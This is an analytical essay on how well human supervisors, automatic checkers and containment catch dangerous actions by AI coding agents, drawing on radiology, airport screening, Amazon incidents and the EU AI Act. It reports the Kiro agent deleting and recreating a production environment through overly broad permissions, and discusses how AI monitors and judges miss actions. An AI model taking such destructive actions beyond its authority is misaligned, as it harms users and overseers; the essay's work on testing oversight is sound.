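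Because the sets include healthy women, PERFORMS can measure false alarms as well as missed cancers. In October 2021, the organisers responded to a growing number of false alarms with an optional set to help readers recognise features that need no further investigation, and 409 readers examined it.

Chen and colleagues say that PERFORMS results accurately reflect how well people read mammograms in real life. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* found that such tests can also predict how readers' cancer detection develops later. But a test set contains far more cancers than ordinary work does, and the experiment by Evans and colleagues suggests that this alone can make readers miss a smaller share of them. The tests may therefore rank readers correctly but overstate how many cancers they catch in practice.

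Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could instead insert known cases into ordinary work as a routine check. This would keep cancer rare among the cases radiologists read, but each radiologist in their experiment saw only seven or eight inserted cases in nine months, too few to score any one radiologist. Inserted cases give a better estimate than a test set of how much a whole team misses, but a test set is more practical for comparing individuals.

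### Wrong advice from a supposed AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from automation bias, which is undue reliance on a machine's advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and used a standard scale called BI-RADS to rate how suspicious each one looked. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as the suggestion of a new AI system, but the researchers had made up the system and prepared the ratings themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

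| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, though they still got most of these mammograms wrong. If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder to read, the AI's suggestions would not account for the whole drop in accuracy. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that inexperienced readers were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram looked.

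Experience gives readers almost no advantage when the AI's advice is right, so overall accuracy can hide how much it helps when the advice is wrong. If an AI gave wrong advice in 5% of cases, the figures in the table imply that inexperienced readers would be correct about 77% of the time and very experienced readers about 80%. An employer who compared only those totals might decide that experience was not worth paying for. To measure marginal detection, the employer would have to look separately at the cases the AI got wrong.

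Experience also helped in a smaller test with real software. In Kim, Schramm and colleagues' *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that can burst. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's findings and once without. In half of the scans, the software had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

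Inexperienced readers were certain that 63% of these harmless spots were not aneurysms when they worked without the software, but only 23% when they used it. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60% to 47%, which could be due to chance, and for very experienced readers it was 63% with and without the software. There were only three readers at each level, so one unusually confident expert could have changed the result a lot.

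The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the software. They found every aneurysm with it, compared with 69% without it. The share of scans without aneurysms that they judged correctly fell from 81% to 66%, although this too could be due to chance. So an AI can help novices catch as many dangers as experts do, but it may also lead them to raise more false alarms. The experiment focused on harmless things that the software had marked, though, not on aneurysms it had missed. Many readers assumed that the software would miss very little. A supervisor who assumed the same of an automatic checker would be poorly prepared for the dangerous actions it missed.

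In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, radiology residents explained why they had changed their ratings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some had overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents changed only their confidence, not their rating, the main reason was trust in the AI.

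*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, another 2026 study of residents, counted an answer as automation bias only if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This is a better measure than accuracy, because people can get a hard case wrong without following the AI's advice. Neither study can show whether expertise protects against automation bias, since residents are still in training. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, reports that experts reading chest X-rays also followed wrong advice, and that clinicians did so even after being told the system was unreliable.

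Experience made a bigger difference in these experiments than in most of the code-review experiments. One likely reason is that a very experienced radiologist has spent years doing almost exactly what the test required, while a programmer with the same number of years may rarely have judged an agent's commands.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Screeners and radiologists know roughly what they are looking for. A gun looks much the same at every airport, so a library of artificial threats stays useful for years. An agent's dangerous actions don't have a consistent appearance, because the same command can clear out a temporary folder or erase a customer's records. People who design seeded tests will also fail to think of some dangers. Wolfe and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into a set of chest scans, and 20 of 24 radiologists looking for small lung nodules didn't report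 it. A supervisor who does well on planted deletions could likewise miss a kind of harm that nobody has planted.

Airports and hospitals also have test cases with answers people can agree on, since a gun is clearly prohibited and a biopsy can confirm a cancer. Whether an agent's action is acceptable often depends on what the user meant, and even the user may not be sure. The two people who graded damage for Tang and colleagues disagreed fairly often. Employers can avoid such disputes by planting only actions that no user would want, but those are probably the easiest to recognise. The resulting score would overstate how well supervisors catch dangerous actions when the request is as vague as "clean up old branches".

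A screener repeats a single task. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually did it for only about 20 minutes before moving to another position. An agent's supervisor may work on a web page in the morning and a payment system in the afternoon, while trying to finish other work. The supervisor's score on the web page may not apply to the payment system. A test in a quiet session set aside for checking prompts would also leave out the distraction that makes supervision hard.

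Planting a test is also more awkward with agents. An artificial gun is only a picture, so it does not matter if the screener studies it closely. A planted command must not run, but a careful supervisor may discover that it is fake by checking which files it would affect or asking the agent why it is needed. Supervisors who investigate are therefore the most likely to see through the test, and the employer should count their investigation as a catch.

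## Rules that assign oversight by seniority or stated competence

Rules about overseeing AI tend to assume that supervisors are competent rather than test them. In 2026, Amazon reportedly wanted junior engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted work, and the EU's AI Act will require many organisations to choose overseers who are competent and trained. By contrast, many airport screeners in the European Union must retrain if their test scores fall too low.

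### Amazon's reported approval rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shop went down for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* then described a briefing note for a meeting of the company's engineers, which listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" in recent months. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted changes.

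Amazon told Fortune that there was no such requirement (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). In its own statement, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI". The outdated page could have misled the engineer directly, but by Amazon's own account the advice came from an AI tool.

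The internal documents suggest more concern about AI than the statement does. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, writes that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and that the later one dropped the reference to AI-assisted changes. Treadwell also wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

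Amazon does seem to have required more approvals for some work. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporarily tightened rules for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. According to NDTV, engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before releasing them. If these rules applied whether or not an engineer had used AI, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI users. Treadwell's note may also have described a plan that Amazon dropped. Nobody has published results from the reported seniority rule, so we can only ask what such a rule would probably achieve.

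### The Kiro interruption

Amazon had already disputed a Financial Times story about one of its agents, according to GeekWire, which summarises both sides. The story concerned a mid-December 2025 interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, use to track their spending. Four people told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours, and that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

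Amazon blamed user error, a role with misconfigured access, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said it received no customer inquiries. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. In TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, an AWS spokesperson said Kiro also requests authorisation by default.

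These accounts are mostly compatible. The newspaper's sources described what the agent did, and Amazon described the access that made it possible. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but might not have done so. The two sides disagree about a second incident. Amazon denied that it had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

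None of the accounts gives the engineers' seniority, so the case can't show whether a more experienced supervisor would have stopped the deletion. Kiro was supposed to need two approvals, but its permissions evidently let it act without them, so the approval rule failed before anyone's judgement mattered. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion whoever was supervising. An engineer who understood cloud permissions well might still have noticed earlier that the role allowed too much.

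Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the ones that customers use. In its statement, Amazon did not mention review by someone more senior.

### What a senior engineer's approval could achieve

A seniority rule guarantees a second reader, which may matter more than the reader's rank. For example, if a junior colleague would catch 40 of 100 serious faults missed by whoever made the change, and a senior colleague would catch 50, then four fifths of the senior colleague's benefit comes from having a second reader at all. The gap between junior and senior reviewers could be larger for faults that take knowledge of the company's systems to spot. A long-serving engineer might have known that the wiki page was out of date. But that knowledge comes from working on a particular system, and a senior engineer who joined last month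 would not have it.

The rule would also slow releases, which would give automated tests time to finish. A junior engineer who has to justify a change to a senior one may check it more carefully first. But engineers may instead check less because they expect the senior reviewer to find any problems. They may also combine several changes into one to avoid asking repeatedly, which would make each review harder.

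The studies of code reviewers found that seniority is a weak guide to who will catch a fault, but workload may be the more immediate problem. Suppose a senior engineer approves changes for six junior colleagues, who each submit five AI-assisted changes a day. At 15 minutes per change, the reviews would take seven and a half hours. At five minutes per change, the engineer could finish in two and a half hours but might catch only 25 of 100 faults, in which case the team would be better off with junior reviewers who had time to read the code.

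The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes the reported rule as moving experienced developers from building to reviewing. That would be a large change for a company that had recently cut many jobs. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents to handle each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages, but engineers who spend their day on urgent incidents have less time to review code, whatever the cause.

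The rule also depends on engineers saying when they have used AI. Someone who asks an AI tool a question and then makes a change by hand may not think of the change as AI-assisted. This may be roughly what happened with the outdated wiki. If Amazon is right that only one of the incidents involved AI, a rule limited to AI-assisted changes would not have covered the others.

Senior engineers' own changes would be exempt, even though their access may be broader and their mistakes more damaging. The temporary rules for 335 systems avoid this problem because they depend on what a change could damage, not on who wrote it. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in an outage on 5 March. A change that could cause a loss like that deserves a second reviewer, however experienced its author is.

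### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Article 14 is mainly about design and requires high-risk systems to be built so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand and monitor the system, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, reject or reverse it, and stop the system, according to The Art of Service's summary in *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*. VDE, a German engineering association, says that how much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context.

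Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). This is more sensible than a rule based on rank, because the word "necessary" ties competence to the task. Authority matters because an overseer may recognise a problem but not be allowed to stop the system. A senior engineer with 30 reviews a day arguably lacks the necessary support.

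The abilities listed in Article 14 suit a system that produces a recommendation, such as a credit score, for a person to accept or reject. They fit agents less well, because an overseer could understand an agent's limits and interpret its command correctly without knowing whether the user had authorised the command. A regulator could read the duty to oversee a system effectively as requiring that knowledge, but the list doesn't mention it.

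Most coding agents are probably outside these rules. The Act's high-risk uses include some in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also covers some AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that repairs a company's website is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants probably would. Draft guidelines could extend the rules further. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, warns that a general-purpose system, including an agent, could count as high-risk if its documentation does not consistently rule out high-risk uses.

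The duties were due to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit assessment | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
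| System already in use or on sale before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for older systems also covers new copies of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. So if a provider first sold a hiring system before the deadline, a company could start using it years after the deadline without having to meet these duties. Frequent updates may make the exemption less useful for agents.

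A weaker duty already applies to coding agents. Article 4 requires providers and deployers of any AI system to support their staff's AI literacy. Under the 2026 amendments, they explicitly don't have to guarantee a specific level of literacy in any individual. An employer can probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if some staff still can't recognise a dangerous command afterwards.

### No minimum detection rate in the Act

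Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false alarm rate, so regulators face the difficult question of what counts as effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers options from simple checklists to much more expensive methods. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer attended a course, but it can't show how often the overseer would press the button when necessary.

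The duty concerning automation bias has a similar weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act requires providers to make awareness of the bias possible, and that this will be hard to enforce. They also note that the Act makes providers more responsible for this than deployers, although deployers choose the overseers and set their workload. The research on clinicians suggests that awareness alone may not prevent the bias.

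A European standard could fill some of these gaps. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so many companies will probably do whatever the standard requires. DIN, the German standards body, published a draft on human oversight in August 2026, and the contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is encouraging. It includes clauses on how quickly people need to react, what to do when they can't intervene in real time, overload, and testing for automation bias, though the last takes up less than a page. No heading mentions a minimum detection rate. According to DIN, the public could comment on the draft until 7 October, so the final version may differ.

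Official guidance is also incomplete. The amended Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on applying both articles, but the draft guidelines from May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. Spain's AI authority, AESIA (2025), has published its own guidance on human oversight, but it contains practical recommendations, so it can't make a detection rate compulsory.

There are good reasons not to write a single minimum detection rate into the law. Companies could meet it by choosing easy test cases, and overseers could meet it by rejecting everything. A rate that is acceptable for one system may also be far too low for another. It would make more sense to require deployers to test overseers on their own task and record both how often they miss wrong decisions and how often they overturn correct ones. For example, a company with a hiring system could insert invented applications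 marked as rejected by the system, some wrongly and some rightly, and count how many of each the overseer reverses. Article 26 does not prevent companies from doing this now to show that their overseers have the necessary competence.

### When oversight makes a flawed system acceptable

The policy researcher Ben Green raises a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He observes that many policies treat an algorithm as acceptable for government use only if a person has some control over the final decision. But if people can't oversee algorithms as the policies intend, the requirement reduces scrutiny of a flawed system without fixing it.

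Suppose an algorithm would wrongly refuse benefits to 1,000 people a year, and the law forbids the government from using it unsupervised. If the government appoints an overseer who catches 15% of these errors, the law permits the system, but 850 people a year are still wrongly refused benefits. Officials may also stop looking for a better algorithm because they believe somebody is checking the results.

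Whether the oversight rule did harm depends on what the government would have done without it. If it would have used the algorithm anyway, the rule helped 150 people. If it would have kept the old process, in which officials made 300 such errors, the rule led to 550 more. If the old process had instead been worse than the supervised algorithm, people would be better off despite the weak oversight. Green's argument is therefore strongest where the overseer's presence decides whether an organisation may use the system.

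Companies rarely need permission to use coding agents, so having an overseer won't usually decide whether they use one, but it can affect how they use it. A manager may give an agent access to a live database, or put off building a sandbox, because a senior engineer approves the agent's actions. If the engineer catches few dangerous actions, the approval rule has made the company less safe by discouraging a better safeguard.

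The EU avoids one version of this problem because, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a company can't escape the high-risk rules by adding a person to the process. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a person's involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Human oversight of a high-risk system also doesn't replace other duties, such as risk management and accuracy. But a company that meets the oversight duty on paper could still overestimate how much protection the oversight provides.

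Green proposes that a government agency should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate before using it, and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would be able to review both. A company could fairly easily apply the oversight requirement to AI agents by asking for a supervisor's test results before counting the supervisor as a safeguard.

### Keeping someone responsible

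Poor detection alone does not justify removing the human supervisor. The EU's data protection authority, the EDPS (2025), considers many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems too optimistic. It still expects oversight to protect people's rights if organisations design it properly, and it sets out practical measures for doing so.

Accountability is a separate purpose of oversight, and it means that someone has to explain what the agent did, fix what they can and bear the consequences. Someone who would miss most dangerous commands at a permission prompt can still do all of this. The responsible person can also decide not to give an agent a certain task, which doesn't require spotting dangerous commands while the agent runs.

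An appeal can correct errors that the overseer missed. A job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects may know that the agent misread a qualification. If the applicant can contact somebody with the power to reverse the decision, the error may be corrected. Appeals work less well for deleted data, because a complaint won't restore a file that has no backup.

Responsibility may also encourage people to prepare. An engineer who must answer for an agent's mistakes has a reason to check its permissions and make a backup before starting it. But the incentives have to be balanced, because reviewers who are blamed for every outage and never for delays will reject sound changes to protect themselves, and they will approve nearly everything if the company complains only about delays.

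The person responsible for an agent should also be able to change what it can access, or at least keep it switched off until somebody else has done so. Amazon blamed the Kiro interruption on a user's error in configuring access. In its later statement about the shop, it accepted that its systems had allowed an engineering team's mistake to have a broader impact than it should have. Someone who only approves finished changes can do little about either problem.

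## Setting autonomy and containment from a measured detection rate

An employer who decides what an agent can reach also decides how much depends on the agent's supervisor. A simple model puts supervision and containment on the same scale:

expected remaining harm per action = p × (1 − m) × (1 − h) × c × H

Here p is the chance that an action is dangerous. The automatic checker stops a share m of the dangerous actions, and the person stops a share h of those the checker missed. H is the harm an action would do if it were neither stopped nor contained, and c is the share of that harm that containment still allows. Without a checker, m is 0, and without containment, c is 1.

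Engineers in the process industries do similar calculations when they combine safeguards against an accident, and they set strict conditions for counting a person as one. Process Improvement Institute (2011) writes that each safeguard must be independent of the others, capable, kept in practice and validated. Some companies don't count people at all, partly because human error is hard to measure. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator in a system with well-designed alarms, instructions and training will fail to act correctly 1 time in 10, and 1 time in 100 at best. Anthropic's testers failed to block the planted command 86% of the time, but a permission prompt comes with no instructions about when to refuse it.

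### What better detection and containment each remove

If there is no checker and supervisors catch 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, 86.4% of the harm remains. Training that raised their detection rate to 30% would reduce the remaining harm by about 19%, to 70%. If the employer instead added containment that removed nine tenths of the possible damage, the remaining harm would fall by 90%.

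To match that containment by detection alone, supervisors would have to leave only a tenth of what they leave now. The detection rate they need is

1 − (0.1 × 0.864) = 91.4%

These percentages don't depend on p or H, which employers rarely know. To express the comparison in money, the table uses invented values: one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and each dangerous action does $100,000 of harm if nothing stops or limits it.

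| Checker catches | Person catches, of what reaches them | Harm containment allows | Expected remaining harm per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 13.6% | 100% | $86.40 |
| No checker | 30% | 100% | $70.00 |
| No checker | 91.4% | 100% | $8.64 |
| No checker | 13.6% | 10% | $8.64 |
| 89% | 5.2% | 100% | $10.45 |
| 89% | 5.2% | 10% | $1.04 |

The nine-tenths figure is also an illustration, and the result depends on it. If containment removed only half the damage, a detection rate of 57% would match it. Yan's participants reached about that rate with requests in plain language, although their task was easier than judging shell commands.

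Containment also works better against some harms than others. A separate backup can undo most of a deletion but none of a leak, while blocking network access can prevent most leaks but few deletions. It is therefore risky to multiply the supervisor's average miss rate by the average share of harm that containment allows. Suppose half of an agent's dangerous actions are deletions and half are equally harmful leaks. Backups undo every deletion, and the supervisor catches every deletion but no leaks. Containment allows half the harm and the supervisor misses half the actions, so multiplying these averages gives an estimate that a quarter of the harm will remain. But half remains, because every leak gets through. Employers should therefore do the calculation separately for each type of action and add up the results.

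### Catching what the checker missed

The person's detection rate in the model must be the rate on actions the checker missed. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of all the planted commands but only 5.2% of those that got past the checker. Using the first rate would put the remaining harm at 9.5% of the total instead of the correct 10.4%. The error is small because both rates are low. A supervisor who caught 80% of all dangerous actions but only 20% of the checker's misses would leave 8.8% of the harm, four times the 2.2% calculated from the overall rate.

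Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different safeguards miss the same actions, using 560 actions that a safeguard should block. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of them, and an AI judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, about what independent errors would produce. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. The second judge caught nearly 90% of all the actions but only about half of those the first had missed. The judges may assess actions in similar ways, or some actions may be hard for any judge, and Yang couldn't separate the two explanations.

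A safeguard's score alone is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to other safeguards. Extending Yang's rules cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that groups of three AI judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions but caught a few that the judges had missed. Yang didn't test people, but the same could be true of them. An accountant with a poor overall score may still be valuable if they recognise improper changes to a ledger that the checker classifies as routine.

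A supervisor can catch an action the checker misses only if they see it. In auto mode, an action that the checker allows runs without a prompt, so the supervisor would have to notice it while watching the agent. For a deletion that takes a second, h is close to zero however skilled the supervisor is. An employer who wants to benefit from a supervisor's skill has to send the most serious actions to both the checker and the supervisor.

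### How many test cases a supervisor needs

An employer can measure h with a seeded test. It collects dangerous actions that the checker would allow, makes harmless imitations of them and mixes these with ordinary requests. If the checker catches 89% of dangerous actions, the employer will need about 264 candidates to find 29 that the checker misses, but software can sort them before anyone takes the test.

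A supervisor whose true detection rate is h has an hⁿ chance of catching n planted actions in a row. Someone who catches half of dangerous actions has a 3.1% chance of catching five in a row (0.5⁵), so five catches out of five support a rate above 50% with 95% confidence. Someone with a 90% rate has a 5.2% chance of catching 28 in a row and a 4.7% chance of catching 29, so supporting a rate above 90% with the same confidence takes 29 catches out of 29.

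| Detection rate to support | With no misses | With one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 of 5 | 7 of 8 |
| Above 90% | 29 of 29 | 45 of 46 |
| Above 99% | 299 of 299 | 472 of 473 |

The employer has to set the number of cases beforehand. A supervisor with a 50% detection rate who took the five-case test ten times would have a 27% chance of passing at least once. An early version of NASA's inspection standard dealt with this by requiring inspectors who failed a test to prove that their skills had improved before they tried again.

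NASA uses the 29-case test for some inspectors who look for cracks in metal parts of crewed spacecraft. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs fewer flawed parts, but it requires an instrument that measures signal strength. A supervisor only approves or rejects an action, so this method can't be used to test supervisors.

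Formal certification is a poor substitute for testing inspectors. EPRI's *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008), a review by a research institute for the electricity industry, reports that experienced, certified inspectors rarely had a pass rate above 50% on their first attempt at realistic tests for nuclear work.

Some of those failures may have been unfair, because strict tests also reject some capable supervisors. A supervisor with a true detection rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of catching 29 dangerous actions in a row. If the test uses 46 dangerous actions and allows one miss, the chance of passing rises to 32%. Failing such a supervisor shows only that the evidence for a rate above 90% is too weak, not that the supervisor is incompetent.

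The test also has to limit false alarms, which NASA requires its inspection tests to measure. If a supervisor correctly approves 59 harmless actions in a row, this supports a false alarm rate below 5%. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 in a row. Some of the harmless actions should look alarming, such as deleting a large folder that the user asked the agent to delete. The employer should leave out cases on which sensible people disagree, and there may be many of these. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers agreed only moderately about the risk of 125 agent actions.

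A score also applies only to the workload at which the employer measured it. Anthropic's testers blocked a much smaller share of dangerous commands after 50 prompts than early in a session. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests tracking how many planted errors reviewers catch and how many approvals they handle per hour. If the load gets too high, the employer can add reviewers or pause less important agents.

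### A graded scheme for three supervisors

To turn these rates into a rule, an employer can choose the largest expected harm per action it will accept, T, and work out how good the supervisor has to be:

required h = 1 − T ÷ [p × (1 − m) × c × H]

If the result is zero or less, the action doesn't need a person's approval.

The numbers in this example are invented. A company accepts an expected harm of 50 cents per action. One in 1,000 actions of each type is dangerous, and the checker catches 90% of the dangerous actions it examines.

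An agent that changes the company's live ledger could do $100,000 of damage, but a separate backup would remove nine tenths of it. The expected harm before a person reviews the request is $1, so the supervisor has to catch 50% of harmful changes. Sending customer data to a new outside server could do $50,000 of damage, and no backup would help. The expected harm before review is $5, so the supervisor has to catch 90% of harmful transfers. The company needs a much better supervisor for data transfers, even though a leak would do half as much damage as a ruined ledger with no backup, because it can't undo a leak.

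Giving the agent full administrative control of the cloud account could cost $1 million, again with nothing to limit the damage. The supervisor would have to catch 99.5% of dangerous actions, and a test would need 598 catches in a row to support that rate. Since nobody is likely to take such a test, the company doesn't give the agent that role. A bad edit to project files under version control costs only $100 to repair. The expected harm is 10 cents even without a checker, so the agent can go ahead.

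The table applies these requirements to three employees. The domain expert is an accountant. Everyone who passed a detection test also kept their false alarms within the company's limit.

| Agent's action | Detection rate required | Novice | Accountant | Security specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit project files under version control | None | Runs without approval | Runs without approval | Runs without approval |
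| Change the live ledger | 50% | Caught 2 of 5: refers to a colleague | Caught 5 of 5: may approve | Caught 3 of 5: refers to a colleague |
| Send customer data to a new server | 90% | Missed the first case: refers to a colleague | Missed the fourth case: refers to a colleague | Caught 29 of 29: may approve |
| Take full control of the cloud account | 99.5% | Agent has no access | Agent has no access | Agent has no access |

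An employee who can't approve an action can send the request to a colleague who passed, or have the agent work on a test copy. The decision doesn't depend on job title, so a novice who caught five out of five improper ledger changes could approve ledger changes, as the accountant does.

Better containment can make the test unnecessary. If the company first stripped names and account numbers from the customer data, and this removed nine tenths of the possible harm, the expected harm would fall from $5 to 50 cents. The agent could then send the data without anyone's approval.

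The required rates are very sensitive to p. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, neither the ledger nor the customer data would need a person's approval. If one in 100 were dangerous, the required rates would rise to 95% and 99%. A company that can't estimate p should use the calculation to rank its actions and rely little on the exact thresholds.

### What published autonomy levels measure

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs all the work and calls on the agent for help. The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck or needs permission for something consequential. An observer can watch and use an emergency off switch but can't otherwise intervene.

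Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. They propose that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy an agent may have, given its tools and surroundings. The developer would have to renew the certificate if either changed. To find the level, evaluators would run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then gradually increase a user's help until the agent succeeded.

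This evaluation measures how much help the agent needs, not how well the user recognises danger, so an agent with an approver-level certificate could have a supervisor who catches 5% of dangerous actions or one who catches 95%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that approvers may become a rubber stamp, but leave the problem open.

Other schemes also focus on the agent or the action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five roles and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a level at which the agent may act only after a person approves, but the definition of that level doesn't specify how good the person has to be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable,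 and matching oversight to an action's risk and reversibility. An agent's good record is evidence that p is low, which is a sound reason to give it more freedom, but a low p doesn't make its supervisor better at catching the remaining dangerous actions.

Codex sets an agent's autonomy based on the type of action and where it takes place. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files if the folder is under version control and only read them if it isn't. By default, the agent has to ask before it edits files outside the folder or uses the network. These defaults are the same for a student and a security engineer, although either can change them.

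Some proposals do measure how well people detect flaws. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests planting flaws, such as code with a backdoor, throughout an AI company's agent activity and reporting the share that neither the AI monitors nor the staff find. In the model, that share is (1 − m) × (1 − h). This figure would show how well the whole system works, but a company would still need separate scores to decide who may approve what.

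### Contain everyone, trust the checker or reward skill

An alternative to the graded scheme is to give every supervisor's agent the same strong containment. Under the model, this is the better choice wherever it is practical, because a sandbox's protection doesn't depend on the supervisor's expertise or alertness. But some work has to affect systems outside the sandbox. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed to leave the sandbox, and a person or an automated system had to judge those. A sandbox also doesn't protect what is inside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without restrictions in a container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including the user's Codex credentials.

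The case for letting checkers replace most approvals is also strong. A person working alone would have to catch 89% of dangerous actions to match a checker that catches 89%. Replacing prompts also saves time. Anthropic reports that people on its business plans who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, though the most productive users may have adopted it first. Yang's results suggest that a company that wants a second safeguard should try fixed rules before another AI judge, because the rules' misses overlapped less with the first judge's.

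Even a company that relies on a checker needs competent people for some decisions. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Such a session probably contains more dangerous actions than usual, unless the checker is repeatedly blocking something harmless. The person therefore takes over when mistakes are unusually likely, possibly after hours of paying little attention.

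Supervisors who pass a test should be allowed to approve more kinds of action. This would reward people for learning to recognise danger, and a security specialist wouldn't have to wait for a colleague's approval. But containment, which limits the damage those actions can do, shouldn't be weakened. Without containment, a supervisor who catches 90% of dangerous actions leaves 10% of the harm. If containment removes nine tenths of the damage, a supervisor who catches 13.6% leaves 8.6% of the harm, and one who catches 90% leaves 1%.

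It makes sense for most companies to start with containment and a checker, since neither depends on who is supervising. Testing supervisors is worthwhile for the serious actions these measures don't cover, especially when judging an action requires knowledge the checker lacks, such as whether anyone should alter last year's accounts.

### Objections to testing supervisors

EPRI notes that each attempt at a nuclear inspection test involves tuition, labour and usually travel expenses, and that people who fail may lose work. NASA avoids testing every inspector by publishing the largest flaws that most qualified inspectors may miss with standard methods. But relying on published figures can leave old assumptions in place for decades. Prosser (2023) reported on a reanalysis of the 1970s data behind NASA's figures and described problems that included test parts poorly suited to some inspection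 methods. The original study also used no parts without flaws, so it couldn't estimate false alarms.

Supervisors of agents would be cheaper to test. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision time for the more detailed prompts was 33 seconds. At that pace, 29 dangerous and 59 harmless actions would take about 48 minutes. Weak candidates would usually finish much sooner, because someone with the testers' 13.6% detection rate has a 98% chance of missing at least one of the first two dangerous actions. Writing realistic cases would probably cost more than giving the test, but companies with similar systems could share the cases.

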